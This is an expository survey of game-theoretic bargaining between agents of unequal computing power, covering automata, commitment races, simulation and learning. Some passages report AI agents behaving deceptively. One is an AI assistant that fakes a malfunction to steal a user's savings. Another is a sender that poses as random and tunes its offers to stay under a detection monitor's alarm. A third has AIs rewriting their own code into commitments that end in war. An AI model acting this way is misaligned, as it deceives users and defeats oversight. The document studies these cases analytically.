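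Under these conditions Alice has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other no matter which automaton Bob has chosen. Roughly, she experiments until she knows how the automaton responds, finds the most profitable cycle of moves, and repeats it forever. Her payoff is her long-run average, so the time she spends learning does not lower it.

Bob can benefit from Alice's greater computing power. He can predict that she will learn his automaton and then play her best reply to it, so he can choose the automaton whose best reply suits him. Gilboa and Samet, whose paper is subtitled "The tyranny of the weak", call this blackmail.

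A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how it can work. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Bob's automaton has four states. As long as Alice cooperates, it alternates between cooperating and defecting. If she ever defects, it defects until she has cooperated twice in a row, and then starts again. Alice has three main options:

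- If she always cooperates, she gets 3 and 0 in turn, an average of 1.5.
- If she always defects, she soon gets 1 in every round.
- If she defects each time the automaton cooperates, she gets 4 once and then 0 twice, an average of about 1.33.

Alice's best reply is to cooperate in every round. Bob then averages 3.5, more than the 3 he would get if both always cooperated, and Alice gets half of what she would have had.

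Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* why the automaton has to be connected. Otherwise it could be "vengeful" and punish Alice forever for something she did early on, before she could know it was forbidden. They extend the result to all finite automata by giving Alice a grace period. Her strategy then only has to be the best of those that make the same moves as it does during the first rounds.

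Learning an opponent's strategy can take a very long time. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob can be an automaton that defects until Alice happens to play a secret sequence of moves. An automaton with 31 states can store a sequence of 30 moves, and Fortnow and Whang show that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a sequence she will fail to play in the first 2^30 rounds. At one round per second, that is about 34 years. Bob does badly in those years too, so he has good reason to make his terms easy to discover. If Alice can read his program, she doesn't have to learn by trial and error, and she won't set off a vengeful punishment by accident.

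Bob's simplicity matters for another reason: he can steer Alice only if she can find the reply he wants from her. Fortnow and Whang also consider opponents that can run any reasonably fast program, a much larger class than finite automata. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some of these programs are so hard to work out that no computable strategy comes close to the best reply, even after a grace period.

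Bob also needs a game in which he can reward or punish Alice. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* shows that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unbounded player can push the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match. Once she can predict Bob's next move, she wins every round, and he has nothing to threaten her with. The stronger player's advantage depends on the size of the gap. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) considered zero-sum games in which both players use automata. Even if one automaton's size is a polynomial of the other's, such as its square or cube, the advantage vanishes as both grow. Bargaining, however, is not zero-sum, and Bob has power over Alice because she loses 10 units if she walks away from the one-line program.

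### When an agent can simulate its predictor

Decision theorists have a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the ability to predict the other side directly harms the agent who has it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

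In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is more powerful than the agent. In the variant known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent is more powerful and can run the predictor's program to find out what it predicted. By then the contents of the closed box are settled, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can work out that an agent who knows the prediction will take both boxes whatever the prediction was. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been unable to run the simulation, and the predictor could tell that it would take only the closed box, the agent would have received $1 million.

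Alice is in the same position when she reads Bob's one-line program. The programmer didn't have to simulate her to know that she would accept 30 once she saw the demand.

One remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it runs the simulation and follow it whatever it learns. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. In Newcomb's problem it would commit to taking only the closed box. In the bargain, Alice would commit to refusing any demand above 50, even after seeing that Bob will not lower his. But the remedy works only if the weaker side can tell that she has adopted it. If Alice's commitment is part of a program too complex for Bob's programmer to analyse, the programmer will still expect her to give in and will still demand 70. She therefore has to make this part of her program simple enough for a weak agent to check.

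### A reputation for not bending

So far Alice has known for certain that Bob will not change his position. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed that even a small chance of this can be enough for a bargainer to gain. In their model, each bargainer is either flexible or unbending, which means it never lowers its demand. Only the bargainer itself knows which type it is. A flexible bargainer can pretend to be unbending for as long as it likes, but the later an agreement comes, the less it gains.

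Suppose unbending agents always demand 65. Alice has a 1 percent chance of being unbending, and Bob has a 5 percent chance. Each day of delay reduces what a deal adds to an agent's 20 by 10 percent. If Alice gives in, she gets 35, a gain of 15, so she loses 1.5 by waiting another day. If Bob gives in, she gets 65, which is 30 more than if she gives in. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for her only if Bob has at least a 5 percent chance of giving in each day. Bob faces the same gains and losses, and in equilibrium each has exactly a 5 percent chance of giving in each day.

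Each day without a concession makes it more likely that the other side is unbending. At this rate, Alice would be certain about Bob after about 60 days, whereas Bob would need about 92 days to become certain about her. But a flexible agent stops fighting once it is sure that the other will never give in, so the two have to reach certainty on the same day. That can happen only if Alice makes up the difference at the start. She gives in immediately with a probability of 80 percent. If she doesn't, the chance that she is unbending rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, which is level with Bob's. A flexible Bob then averages

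0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 35 = 59

while a flexible Alice gets 35. A difference of 4 percentage points in how likely they are to be stubborn has moved the split a long way from 50/50.

Alice can recover some of this by asking for less. Suppose the chance that she is unbending is again 1 percent, but an unbending Alice would demand 55. Bob now gets 45 if he gives in, so he loses more by waiting, and Alice has to give in at a higher rate to keep him willing to wait. Each day that she holds out is then stronger evidence that she is unbending. Using the same steps, I find that Bob is now the one who has to give in at the start, with a probability of about 21 percent, and Alice averages 39. Abreu and Gul found that if many different demands are possible and unbending agents are very rare on both sides, the split depends almost entirely on how patient each side is.

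The model does not include computing power, but computing power would affect how believable Bob is as an unbending type. A short program that ignores its surroundings is more believable in that role than a large system that visibly revises its plans. This helps Bob as long as Alice has to guess his type. If she can read his program, she will know at once whether he is only imitating stubbornness.

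### Commitment races

If an agent can gain by ignoring the other side, capable agents may try to do it too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead them to bind themselves far too early. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible demand, and makes one itself whenever it expects the other side to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time, so each has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other.

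Not looking ahead is dangerous if both agents do it. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two highly capable AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

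In the ordinary bargain over 100 units, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give 50/50. But suppose Bob has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution is still 50/50. Alice could now gain at most 60 and Bob at most 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 60 units and him 40. These are gains of 40 and 20, two thirds of each agent's maximum. If Alice insists on 60 units and Bob on 50, their demands add up to 110. They then lose the entire gain of 60 over a difference of 10 units, even though each asked only for what it considers fair.

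Kokotajlo describes the claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and supports them with examples rather than a formal model. People rarely get caught in commitment races. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do it by changing its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are.

The main reply is that capable agents would refuse to reward crude commitments, so nobody would gain by making them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) discusses an agent that turns itself into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum. Punishing a rock is pointless, but a policy of refusing such ultimatums can deter agents from creating one.

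Whether the policy pays depends on how many agents it deters. Suppose everyone Alice meets will demand 70 if she gives in to such demands. If she refuses them, a fraction f of these agents will demand 70 anyway, because they never considered how she would respond, and the others will settle for 50. Giving in brings her 30 every time. Refusing brings her

20f + 50(1 − f) = 50 − 30f

which is better as long as f is below two thirds.

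She could do better still by making an exception for agents that committed with no idea of how she would respond. She would give in to them and refuse the rest. This gains her 10 units each time she meets one, and it doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, since by definition the agents it applies to did not know about it. The post's author came to see this as a possibly fatal flaw in the reply, because if capable agents make the exception, an agent that commits in ignorance wins after all.

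A Bob who is too weak to model Alice qualifies for the exception, so low computing power can protect him even from an opponent who has thought carefully about commitment races. But if a capable developer wrote his program with opponents like Alice in mind, the developer's foresight gives her a reason to refuse. To apply her policy well, Alice needs to know who designed Bob and what they could foresee, and she may not be able to tell this from his code.

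Refusal also has the problem of the two AIs at war, because it is itself a commitment and works only on an agent that adjusts to it. If both sides are determined to refuse unfair demands and disagree about what is fair, neither adjusts. The 2025 post proposes penalties that grow with the size of the disagreement. Suppose each side claims 51 percent of a pie without seeing the other's claim. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, so a small misjudgement causes only a small loss, but the losses grow quickly as the claims rise. If both claim d percent under the same kind of rule, each keeps 200 − 3d percent. Two claims of 60 leave each side with 20 percent, and two claims of 67 leave them with nothing.

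### Why Bob may prefer not to look

DiGiovanni's 2026 work on AI bargaining includes a more exact account of why agents might commit blindly. It again assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, and addresses why the agents' demands might still clash.

Bob could avoid a clash by first reading Alice's program, perhaps on a trusted server where she has registered it, and then choosing a compatible demand. But Alice can anticipate this. If Bob looks first, he probably intends to adapt to what he finds, so he is more likely to concede. Alice therefore has a reason to add a clause that demands more if Bob looked at her program before committing to his own. If she cannot write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he accesses it.

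Bob can anticipate the clause in turn. Suppose he expects Alice to demand 75 if he looks. Looking then guarantees him 25. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program turns out to demand no more than half, and 20 otherwise. If p is the probability that it does, not looking is better when

20 + 30p > 25, which means p > 1/6

Even if Bob thinks Alice will probably be greedy, he may prefer to take the risk.

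Bob could instead commit blindly to a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash. But Alice has the same reason to take advantage of this, by including a clause that demands more from any program that backs down in a clash. Reasoning alike may not lead the two to compatible demands either, because agents who accept the same theory of rational choice can still model the situation differently or have different evidence. Bob's choice depends on his beliefs, his attitude to risk and how bad a conflict would be, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that conflict is inevitable.

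The argument treats the two agents alike, but a gap in computing power can make it favour Bob, the weaker one. If Alice can see that Bob lacks the computing power to analyse her program, she has little reason to suspect that he has adapted to it. Alice, however, may be able to simulate Bob without leaving a trace, so she would find it hard to prove that she hasn't. Bob's program could assume that any agent able to simulate him has done so, and demand 70 from it.

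DiGiovanni objects to explaining Bob's behaviour by saying that he doesn't want to be exploited, a common shortcut in discussions like this one. It leaves out what Bob believes Alice's program will do in response to each of his options, and why he expects one of them to turn out best. It can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose Alice offers a safe Pareto improvement, which would leave neither of them worse off. Someone who thinks that responding to the other side makes an agent exploitable might expect Bob to ignore the offer. But Bob has a reason to ignore it only if he expects to lose by responding to this particular kind of information. Absolute and relative exploitation describe the outcome of a bargain, and they cannot explain why anyone chose to commit.

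### Commitments that can still be revoked

If the trouble comes from commitments that become final too early, one solution is to make them final later. A protocol called Boomerang does this with a shared registry that records when each agent publishes a commitment. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke its commitment, and reveals the decision afterwards. An agent whose commitment becomes final later can make its decision depend on what the earlier agent decided.

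Suppose Alice publishes a demand for 70 and Bob publishes the same demand a second later, before he has seen hers. Without the protocol, both would get 20. With it, Bob can submit the decision "if Alice keeps her demand, I revoke mine". Alice keeps hers, and they divide the 100 units 70/30. Bob could also insist on his demand to try to scare her, but both know that he was second and that only he can make his decision conditional, so backing down is his obvious choice.

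Another rule lets the second agent offer a better arrangement. In a game of chicken, the second driver would lose 20 by swerving and the first would gain 10. The second could instead propose that both stop, offering to pay the first driver 1 and publicly acknowledge that the first was braver. The first driver would then get 11 and the second would lose only 1. The first can safely agree because the protocol lets it revoke its original commitment on condition that the second keeps the new one.

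Boomerang prevents the crash but still rewards whoever commits first. A weak agent with a one-line program may well do so before a strong one that is still analysing the bargain. The protocol also depends on agents being unable to make credible commitments elsewhere, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. An agent could, for example, pay a trusted intermediary to submit its sealed decision and then announce it publicly.

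Agents can also postpone thinking about what particular opponents might demand, instead of postponing their commitments. An agent could first work out and adopt general principles for bargaining, and only then consider particular opponents. Alice can use her extra computing power to work out these principles without giving anyone a reason to make demands of her. This works only if she can study bargaining in general without accidentally predicting what a particular opponent will do.

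### Complexity and equal splits

Limited reasoning can help Bob in another way when Alice does not know what he will accept. Suppose she considers every minimum between 20 and 100 equally likely. If she offers him x, he accepts with probability (x − 20)/80, and she averages

[(x − 20)(100 − x) + 20(100 − x)]/80 = x(100 − x)/80

which is highest when x is 50. Alice offers an equal split although she doesn't care about fairness and Bob might have accepted 25.

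Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. Three players divided a prize by majority vote, so a proposer needed only one other player's support. Games had a limit of one, two or three rounds. If a proposal failed, play moved to the next round, and if every proposal failed, the players received fixed default shares. In the three-round games, the same player could be chosen to propose again. At Irvine, 57 students played the one-round and two-round games and 138 played three-round games. At Caltech, 33 played the one-round and two-round games and 39 played three-round games. Each group played the same game 15 or 20 times with changing partners, and the results below come from the second half, when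 the players had some experience.

In the one-round game, the proposer and one other player had default shares of 5 percent, and the third player had 90 percent. The proposer's obvious partner is the other player with 5 percent, and the proposer should be able to keep 95 percent. The best strategy is less obvious in the two-round game, where both proposers had default shares of 5 percent and the player who never got to propose had 90 percent. Despite this large default share, the third player is in theory the weak one in the first round, because if the first proposal fails, the second proposer can win the vote by giving the first proposer 5 percent and the third player nothing. The third player should therefore support even a first proposal that gives the first proposer everything. With three rounds and default shares of zero, the players have to think one step further ahead.

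The table shows the results of the shortest and longest games in the version of the three-round game where players learned one round ahead who would propose next.

| Students | Rounds | Offers to a single partner that went to the weak one | Proposer's average share in those offers | Accepted first proposals with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1 | 100% | 77% | 22% |
| Caltech | 3 | 75% | just over 50% | 52% |
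| Irvine | 1 | 99% | 70% | 13% |
| Irvine | 3 | 54% | 52% | 81% |

The last column includes splits among all three players and equal splits between two players that left the third with nothing. In the two-round game, nearly two thirds of the Irvine students' offers to a single partner went to the wrong player, compared with 12 percent at Caltech.

Fairness alone does not explain the students' offers, because when the game was easy to understand, most proposers looked for the weak partner and kept far more than half. In the longer games, they had trouble finding that partner, and the weak players often did not realise that they were weak. At Irvine, weak players in the three-round games were no easier to win over than strong ones. Voters also began to care about equality, which had not affected their votes in the one-round games. Given how people voted, Agranov and colleagues found that offering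 a weak partner an equal split was close to the best a proposer could do. A proposer who had worked out the theoretical solution would have gained little by acting on it, because the weak partner had not worked it out.

The effect may depend on the setting. Agranov and colleagues point out that earlier experiments with two bargainers gave mixed results, and that in one from 1985, the two-round game produced less equal outcomes than the one-round game. Their own experiment also varied the difficulty of the game, and students bargained only with others from their own university. Caltech students, who score higher on standardised mathematics tests, therefore never faced Irvine students, so the results do not show what a much stronger proposer would have obtained from a weaker partner. Such a proposer would still have had to guess which offers the partner would accept, and that uncertainty protects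 the partner. Bob loses this protection if Alice can read in his program that he would accept 25.

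## Predicting or simulating the weaker agent

If Alice can run a copy of Bob's program before she makes an offer, she can find out the least he will accept. Suppose the program accepts any whole number of units at or above a minimum between 21 and 80. Alice first tests an offer of 50. She then tests 35 if the copy accepts or 65 if it refuses. Each test halves the range, so six are enough to find the minimum. If it is 25, she offers 25 and keeps 75.

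Bob can't do the same to her. Her program runs his six times, so a full simulation of her on his machine would take more than six times as long as one of his decisions.

The search finds Bob's minimum but cannot lower it, so the one-line program in the previous section, which demands 70, still gets 70.

The search also fails if Bob's choice is truly random. Suppose he tosses a coin after the offer arrives, and accepts anything from 25 upwards on heads but only 50 or more on tails. Alice can run his program a thousand times and learn the odds, but not how the coin will land. An offer of 25 brings her

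0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 20 = 47.5

on average, and an offer of 50 brings her 50. She therefore offers 50, and Bob does as well as if he had always insisted on half.

This works only if Alice can't predict the coin. Programs often compute their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. If Alice can read the seed, she offers 25 whenever the result will be heads and 50 whenever it will be tails, so she averages 62.5 and Bob averages 37.5. The coin also must not favour heads too much. If heads comes up 60 percent of the time, an offer of 25 brings Alice 53 on average, so she makes that offer and Bob averages only 23.

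### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, learn exactly what the other will do, and choose the best reply. The other player does not know whether it has been simulated, or at least cannot react to it.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this, so she walks out and neither side gains anything. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in an isolated test environment. If the test shows the AI will defect, she walks out.

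The table shows the gains in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| Alice's choice | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Simulate, then decide | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her $7,000. If she never did, Bobble would steal. In the equilibrium with simulation, both sides therefore randomise. Suppose the AI defects with probability d. Alice is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when

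25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7

which gives d = 7 percent. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it earns 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. Bobble, the side that Alice can simulate, gains more than she does.

When simulation is cheaper, Bobble defects less often. Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. At a price of $1,000 per simulation, Bobble defects 1 percent of the time and Alice gains $23,750 on average. At $20,000, her average gain falls to zero.

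Kovařík and colleagues proved a general version of this result for games in which both players would be better off if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. If simulation uses few enough resources, such a game has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without simulation. But the players may not reach it. In Alice's case, there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out without simulating Bobble.

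The model assumes that simulation also reveals how the AI's coin tosses will land. Suppose instead that Alice could see, at no cost, how often the AI defects but not when. Bobble could then make it defect just under 20 percent of the time. Alice would still trust it, because

0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0

and she gains slightly more than nothing at any lower rate. Bobble would average almost $50,000, twice as much as before. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) analyses games in which this weaker kind of simulation has a price. In one case, the only equilibrium is again mixed. If the first player always paid to simulate, the second would behave just well enough to earn trust, and paying would be a waste. If the first player always trusted, the second would defect.

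### When simulation does harm

Trust games are a favourable case for simulation, because both players want Alice to be able to check what Bob will do. In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the player who uses it. For example, if Bob picks a number and pays Alice when she guesses it, he wants to be as hard to simulate as possible.

Simulation can also harm the player who uses it. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which Alice chooses the row, Bob chooses the column, and her payoff is listed first.

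| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob plays Left because it is better for him whatever Alice does, and Alice plays Down, which gives her 2. If Bob knows that Alice will see his choice and respond to it, he does better with Right. Her best response is then Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. If simulation is free, the original outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If Alice were paid to simulate, she would always do it, and that outcome would disappear.

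Both sides can also lose when the stronger agent can simulate the weaker one. Suppose Alice proposes a joint business that would earn her and Bob 100 each, with Bob keeping the profits in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she would not try to guess it. But if she can easily simulate how Bob picks the password, she will steal the money. Bob expects this and turns the business down, so Alice's ability to simulate him leaves each of them 100 worse off.

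These results depend on Alice always playing her best reply to what she finds. In the bargain over 100, that would let Bob demand 79. An updateless Alice avoids this by deciding, before she looks, to offer each program its minimum but never more than 50. If Bob knows about this commitment, he has no reason to set his minimum above or below 50. Alice gets more than half only against programs whose designers did not expect her to look, or did not understand what she would do with the result.

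### Programs that simulate each other

If Alice's program runs Bob's, and Bob's runs Alice's, neither may ever finish. Cooper and colleagues build on a program that Oesterheld designed in 2019 to avoid this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program cooperates with a small probability, say 10 percent, without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates without running the other, which at 10 percent happens after nine simulations on average. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation, including the two playing the game.

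With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that always defects against this program gets 3 in the 10 percent of cases where the program cooperates blindly and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.2, compared with 2 for cooperating. Unlike FairBot, this program doesn't need to prove anything about its opponent, so it also works when the opponent is a large neural network that nobody can analyse.

The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game. Each simulated program takes the place of an earlier round, and no program can detect whether it is the real one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) shows that when players can jointly simulate their own interaction, with further simulations inside it, their game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. It therefore has a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's.

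Oesterheld's method fails with three or more players because a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number that sets how many layers of simulation it will run. The program then gives the programs it simulates random numbers that place them in earlier layers. If all programs can read the same random numbers, this method again gives a full folk theorem.

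If each program has only its own random numbers, the programs cannot sustain some outcomes. In one example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold while the others cooperate gets 14, and the other two can stop this only if both hire lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other programs may detect this three quarters of the time, but because their random numbers are independent, both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting too, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that relies on simulation alone can secure full cooperation here. The folk theorem still holds without shared random numbers when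 each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action.

Another of their examples involves only two players and suits a gap in computing power. Alice has $3. She can keep it or send it to Bob, in which case it doubles to $6. Bob then keeps everything or returns $4. Cooper and colleagues show that their standard programs, which simulate each other, cannot sustain the outcome in which Alice sends the money and Bob returns $4, but that a lopsided pair of programs can. Bob's program returns the $4 without simulating anyone. Alice's program runs Bob's twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

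Two runs are necessary because Bob's program might be greedy only some of the time. If it is greedy with probability q and Alice runs it once, Bob averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q)

which is 2.25 when q is a quarter, more than the $2 he gets by being fair. If she runs it twice, he averages

(1 − q)²(2 + 4q)

which is never more than 2. Here Alice's extra computation benefits both of them. Bob needs almost none of his own, as long as she can check that the program she runs is the one he will use.

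### How large the gap has to be

If Alice has a copy of Bob's program, she needs only enough computing time to run it. If she has to predict him from his past moves instead, she may need far more computing power than he has. In repeated zero-sum games, for example, Ben-Porath's theorem implies that Alice gets no lasting advantage from an automaton polynomially larger than Bob's, and that hers has to be exponentially larger.

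Matching Pennies shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose Bob draws a list of 100 moves at random, then uses a 100-state automaton to repeat it. Alice could predict him by remembering his last 100 moves and expecting the same ones again. But her automaton would need a separate state for each list it might have to remember, and there are 2^100 possible lists, or about 10^30. With a million states, the cube of Bob's 100, it could remember only about 20 moves.

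The requirement is easier to meet than it appears, because it applies to the number of states rather than the amount of memory. A machine with 2^100 states needs only 100 bits of memory, far less than a cheap phone has. Bob's automaton replays a fixed list, and Alice can predict it if she can write down a list of the same length as she plays. Almost any modern program can do that, so the theorem gives a small Bob little protection against an ordinary computer.

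Alice also needs time to learn. According to *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)*, a player with unlimited memory can effectively predict an automaton with k states once the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds. For 100 states, k log k is about 500. Researchers conjecture that the advantage disappears in much shorter games. Most bargains are this short, since Alice may meet Bob only once.

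Prediction is also easier than finding the best reply. The previous section's automaton, which waited for a secret sequence of 30 moves, was perfectly predictable because it defected every time, but Alice could still spend decades without finding out how to make it cooperate.

### Secret keys

Bob can be unpredictable even with little memory if he can keep a key secret. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short key into a long stream of coin tosses in a fraction of a second, and no known efficient method can distinguish these tosses from real ones. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. After Alice has seen a few hundred tosses, probably only one key fits them, so with unlimited computing power she could predict all the rest. But at a billion billion keys per second, she would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

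Bob can therefore stop Alice from predicting his tosses without matching her computing power, as long as he keeps the key out of the program he shows her. He can still use some programs that depend on her reading them. In the coin-toss example, he could publish the rule and the odds and keep only the key secret, and Alice would still offer him 50.

Secrets can also help several weak agents act together. Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, modelled the players of a repeated game as efficient programs that can communicate only in public. He assumed they have a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. He proved a folk theorem in which the other players can push a player's payoff down to the level they could reach by coordinating their random choices, which can be lower than if they randomized independently.

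Suppose Alice and two Bobs each choose heads or tails, and Alice loses 1 if both Bobs choose the opposite of what she chose. If the Bobs toss separate coins, she loses a quarter of the time. If they first agree on a secret key through encrypted messages, they can make the same random choice every round, and she loses half the time. Alice sees every message, but this helps her only if she can break the encryption, in which case she can predict their choice and never lose.

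In a two-player game, a player has nobody to coordinate with. Gossner's players also all face the same kind of computational limit, so his theorem does not measure what a stronger player gains over a weaker one. It still shows that players with limited computing power can threaten harsher punishments than independent play would allow.

Encryption can also make equilibria easier to find. Earlier work had suggested that computing even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game is intractable. Halpern, Pass and Seeman showed in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) that an efficient algorithm can find one if the players are efficient programs that remember what has happened and can use public-key encryption.

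### Reasoning one level deeper

An agent can also mislead another by modelling how the other forms its beliefs. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *ℵ-IPOMDP* with agents that differ in their depth of reasoning. In such models, an agent considers only opponents that reason less deeply than it does, so no amount of evidence can lead it to recognise one that reasons more deeply.

The simulated agents play 12 rounds of an ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes that the sender is one of three simple types. One type wants to keep at least 10 percent and another at least 50 percent, and both raise their offers after a refusal. The third makes random offers and ignores refusals. The receiver does best by refusing low offers from the first two types and accepting every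 offer from the random type.

A sender that reasons one level deeper can predict all of this, so it pretends to be random. It starts with a fairly high offer, which the other two types would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver believes the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps believing this, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The sender keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects, depending on how much the sender wants for itself.

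This is relative exploitation, since the receiver would have got nothing without a deal. The trick depends on the receiver trying to work out who it is facing. If Bob refused every offer below a fixed share, he would infer nothing from a generous first offer, so the trick would not work.

Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a defence that does not require deeper reasoning. The receiver checks whether the game is going as it would with a sender of a type it knows. One test compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the result with simulated sequences from each known type. Offers that repeat too often compress too well to be random. The other test checks whether the receiver's total earnings are within the expected range. If no known type passes both tests, the receiver refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

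The receiver still doesn't know what the sender is doing. But the sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusals and tries to avoid them. It continues to pose as random, but now it has to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total close to what a random sender would have given. In one setup, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. The threat works only because the sender can predict that the receiver will refuse.

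The receiver does not always earn more when the gap is smaller. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two tests. Against the deceptive sender that wanted only 10 percent, some combinations left the receiver's earnings about the same and others cut them by more than half. The sender that wanted 50 percent agreed to deal only when the tests were lenient. Strict tests also raised false alarms against senders that really were random, so the receiver refused offers it should have accepted. No combination was best against all three opponents. A deceptive sender can also calculate exactly when the alarm will go off and take as much as possible without triggering it.

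Alon and colleagues ran a second experiment with a zero-sum game in which one player knows which of two payoff tables applies and the other must infer it from the first player's moves. When the informed player reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, it bluffed about the table and finished 7 points ahead on average. An uninformed player that reasoned one level deeper than that recognized the bluff and exploited it. With the detection method, the informed player noticed that something was wrong and switched to the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, after which both players got 0.

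The informed player lost nothing by playing the safest strategy, because in a zero-sum game that strategy is also a good reply to a stronger opponent. In bargaining, however, if Bob becomes suspicious and refuses every offer, he loses all the remaining deals, including the fair ones.

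## Exploiting the way the weaker agent learns

If Bob deals with Alice every day, he doesn't need a model of her. He can try different responses, record what each one earns, and repeat whatever does well. This makes him the model-free agent in Clifton's open question. Programs of this kind already bid in advertising auctions and set prices. The danger is that Alice may know his learning rule and choose today's move for its effect on what he does next month.

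### Regret

Regret is what a learner lost by not using the best single action throughout. Suppose Alice offers Bob 30 of the 100 units on each of 1,000 days, and he refuses 400 of these offers. He earns 26,000 units, while accepting every day would have earned him 30,000, so his regret is 4 units a day. In general, if u_t(b) is what action b would have earned him in round t, and b_t is the action he took, his regret per round after T rounds is

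[max_b Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t)] / T

The comparison leaves Alice's moves as they were, and ignores that she might have responded to different behaviour.

A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero however the other side plays. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that such a learner must randomise, because an opponent who could predict its next action could make that action worthless every time. A common method, exponential weights, picks each action with probability proportional to a weight, which grows with what the action would have earned so far. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 100, and 10,000 rounds, the method's regret is at most about 2 units a round.

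This is enough to guarantee Bob his security level in the long run. Suppose some strategy, perhaps a random mix of actions, guarantees him 20 a round. The mix earns an average of what its actions earn, so at least one of those actions would have earned 20 or more. Bob's average approaches that of the best action, so it can't stay below 20. If he can always refuse and Alice can't threaten him, he may lose a little while he learns, but the only lasting harm she can do him is relative exploitation.

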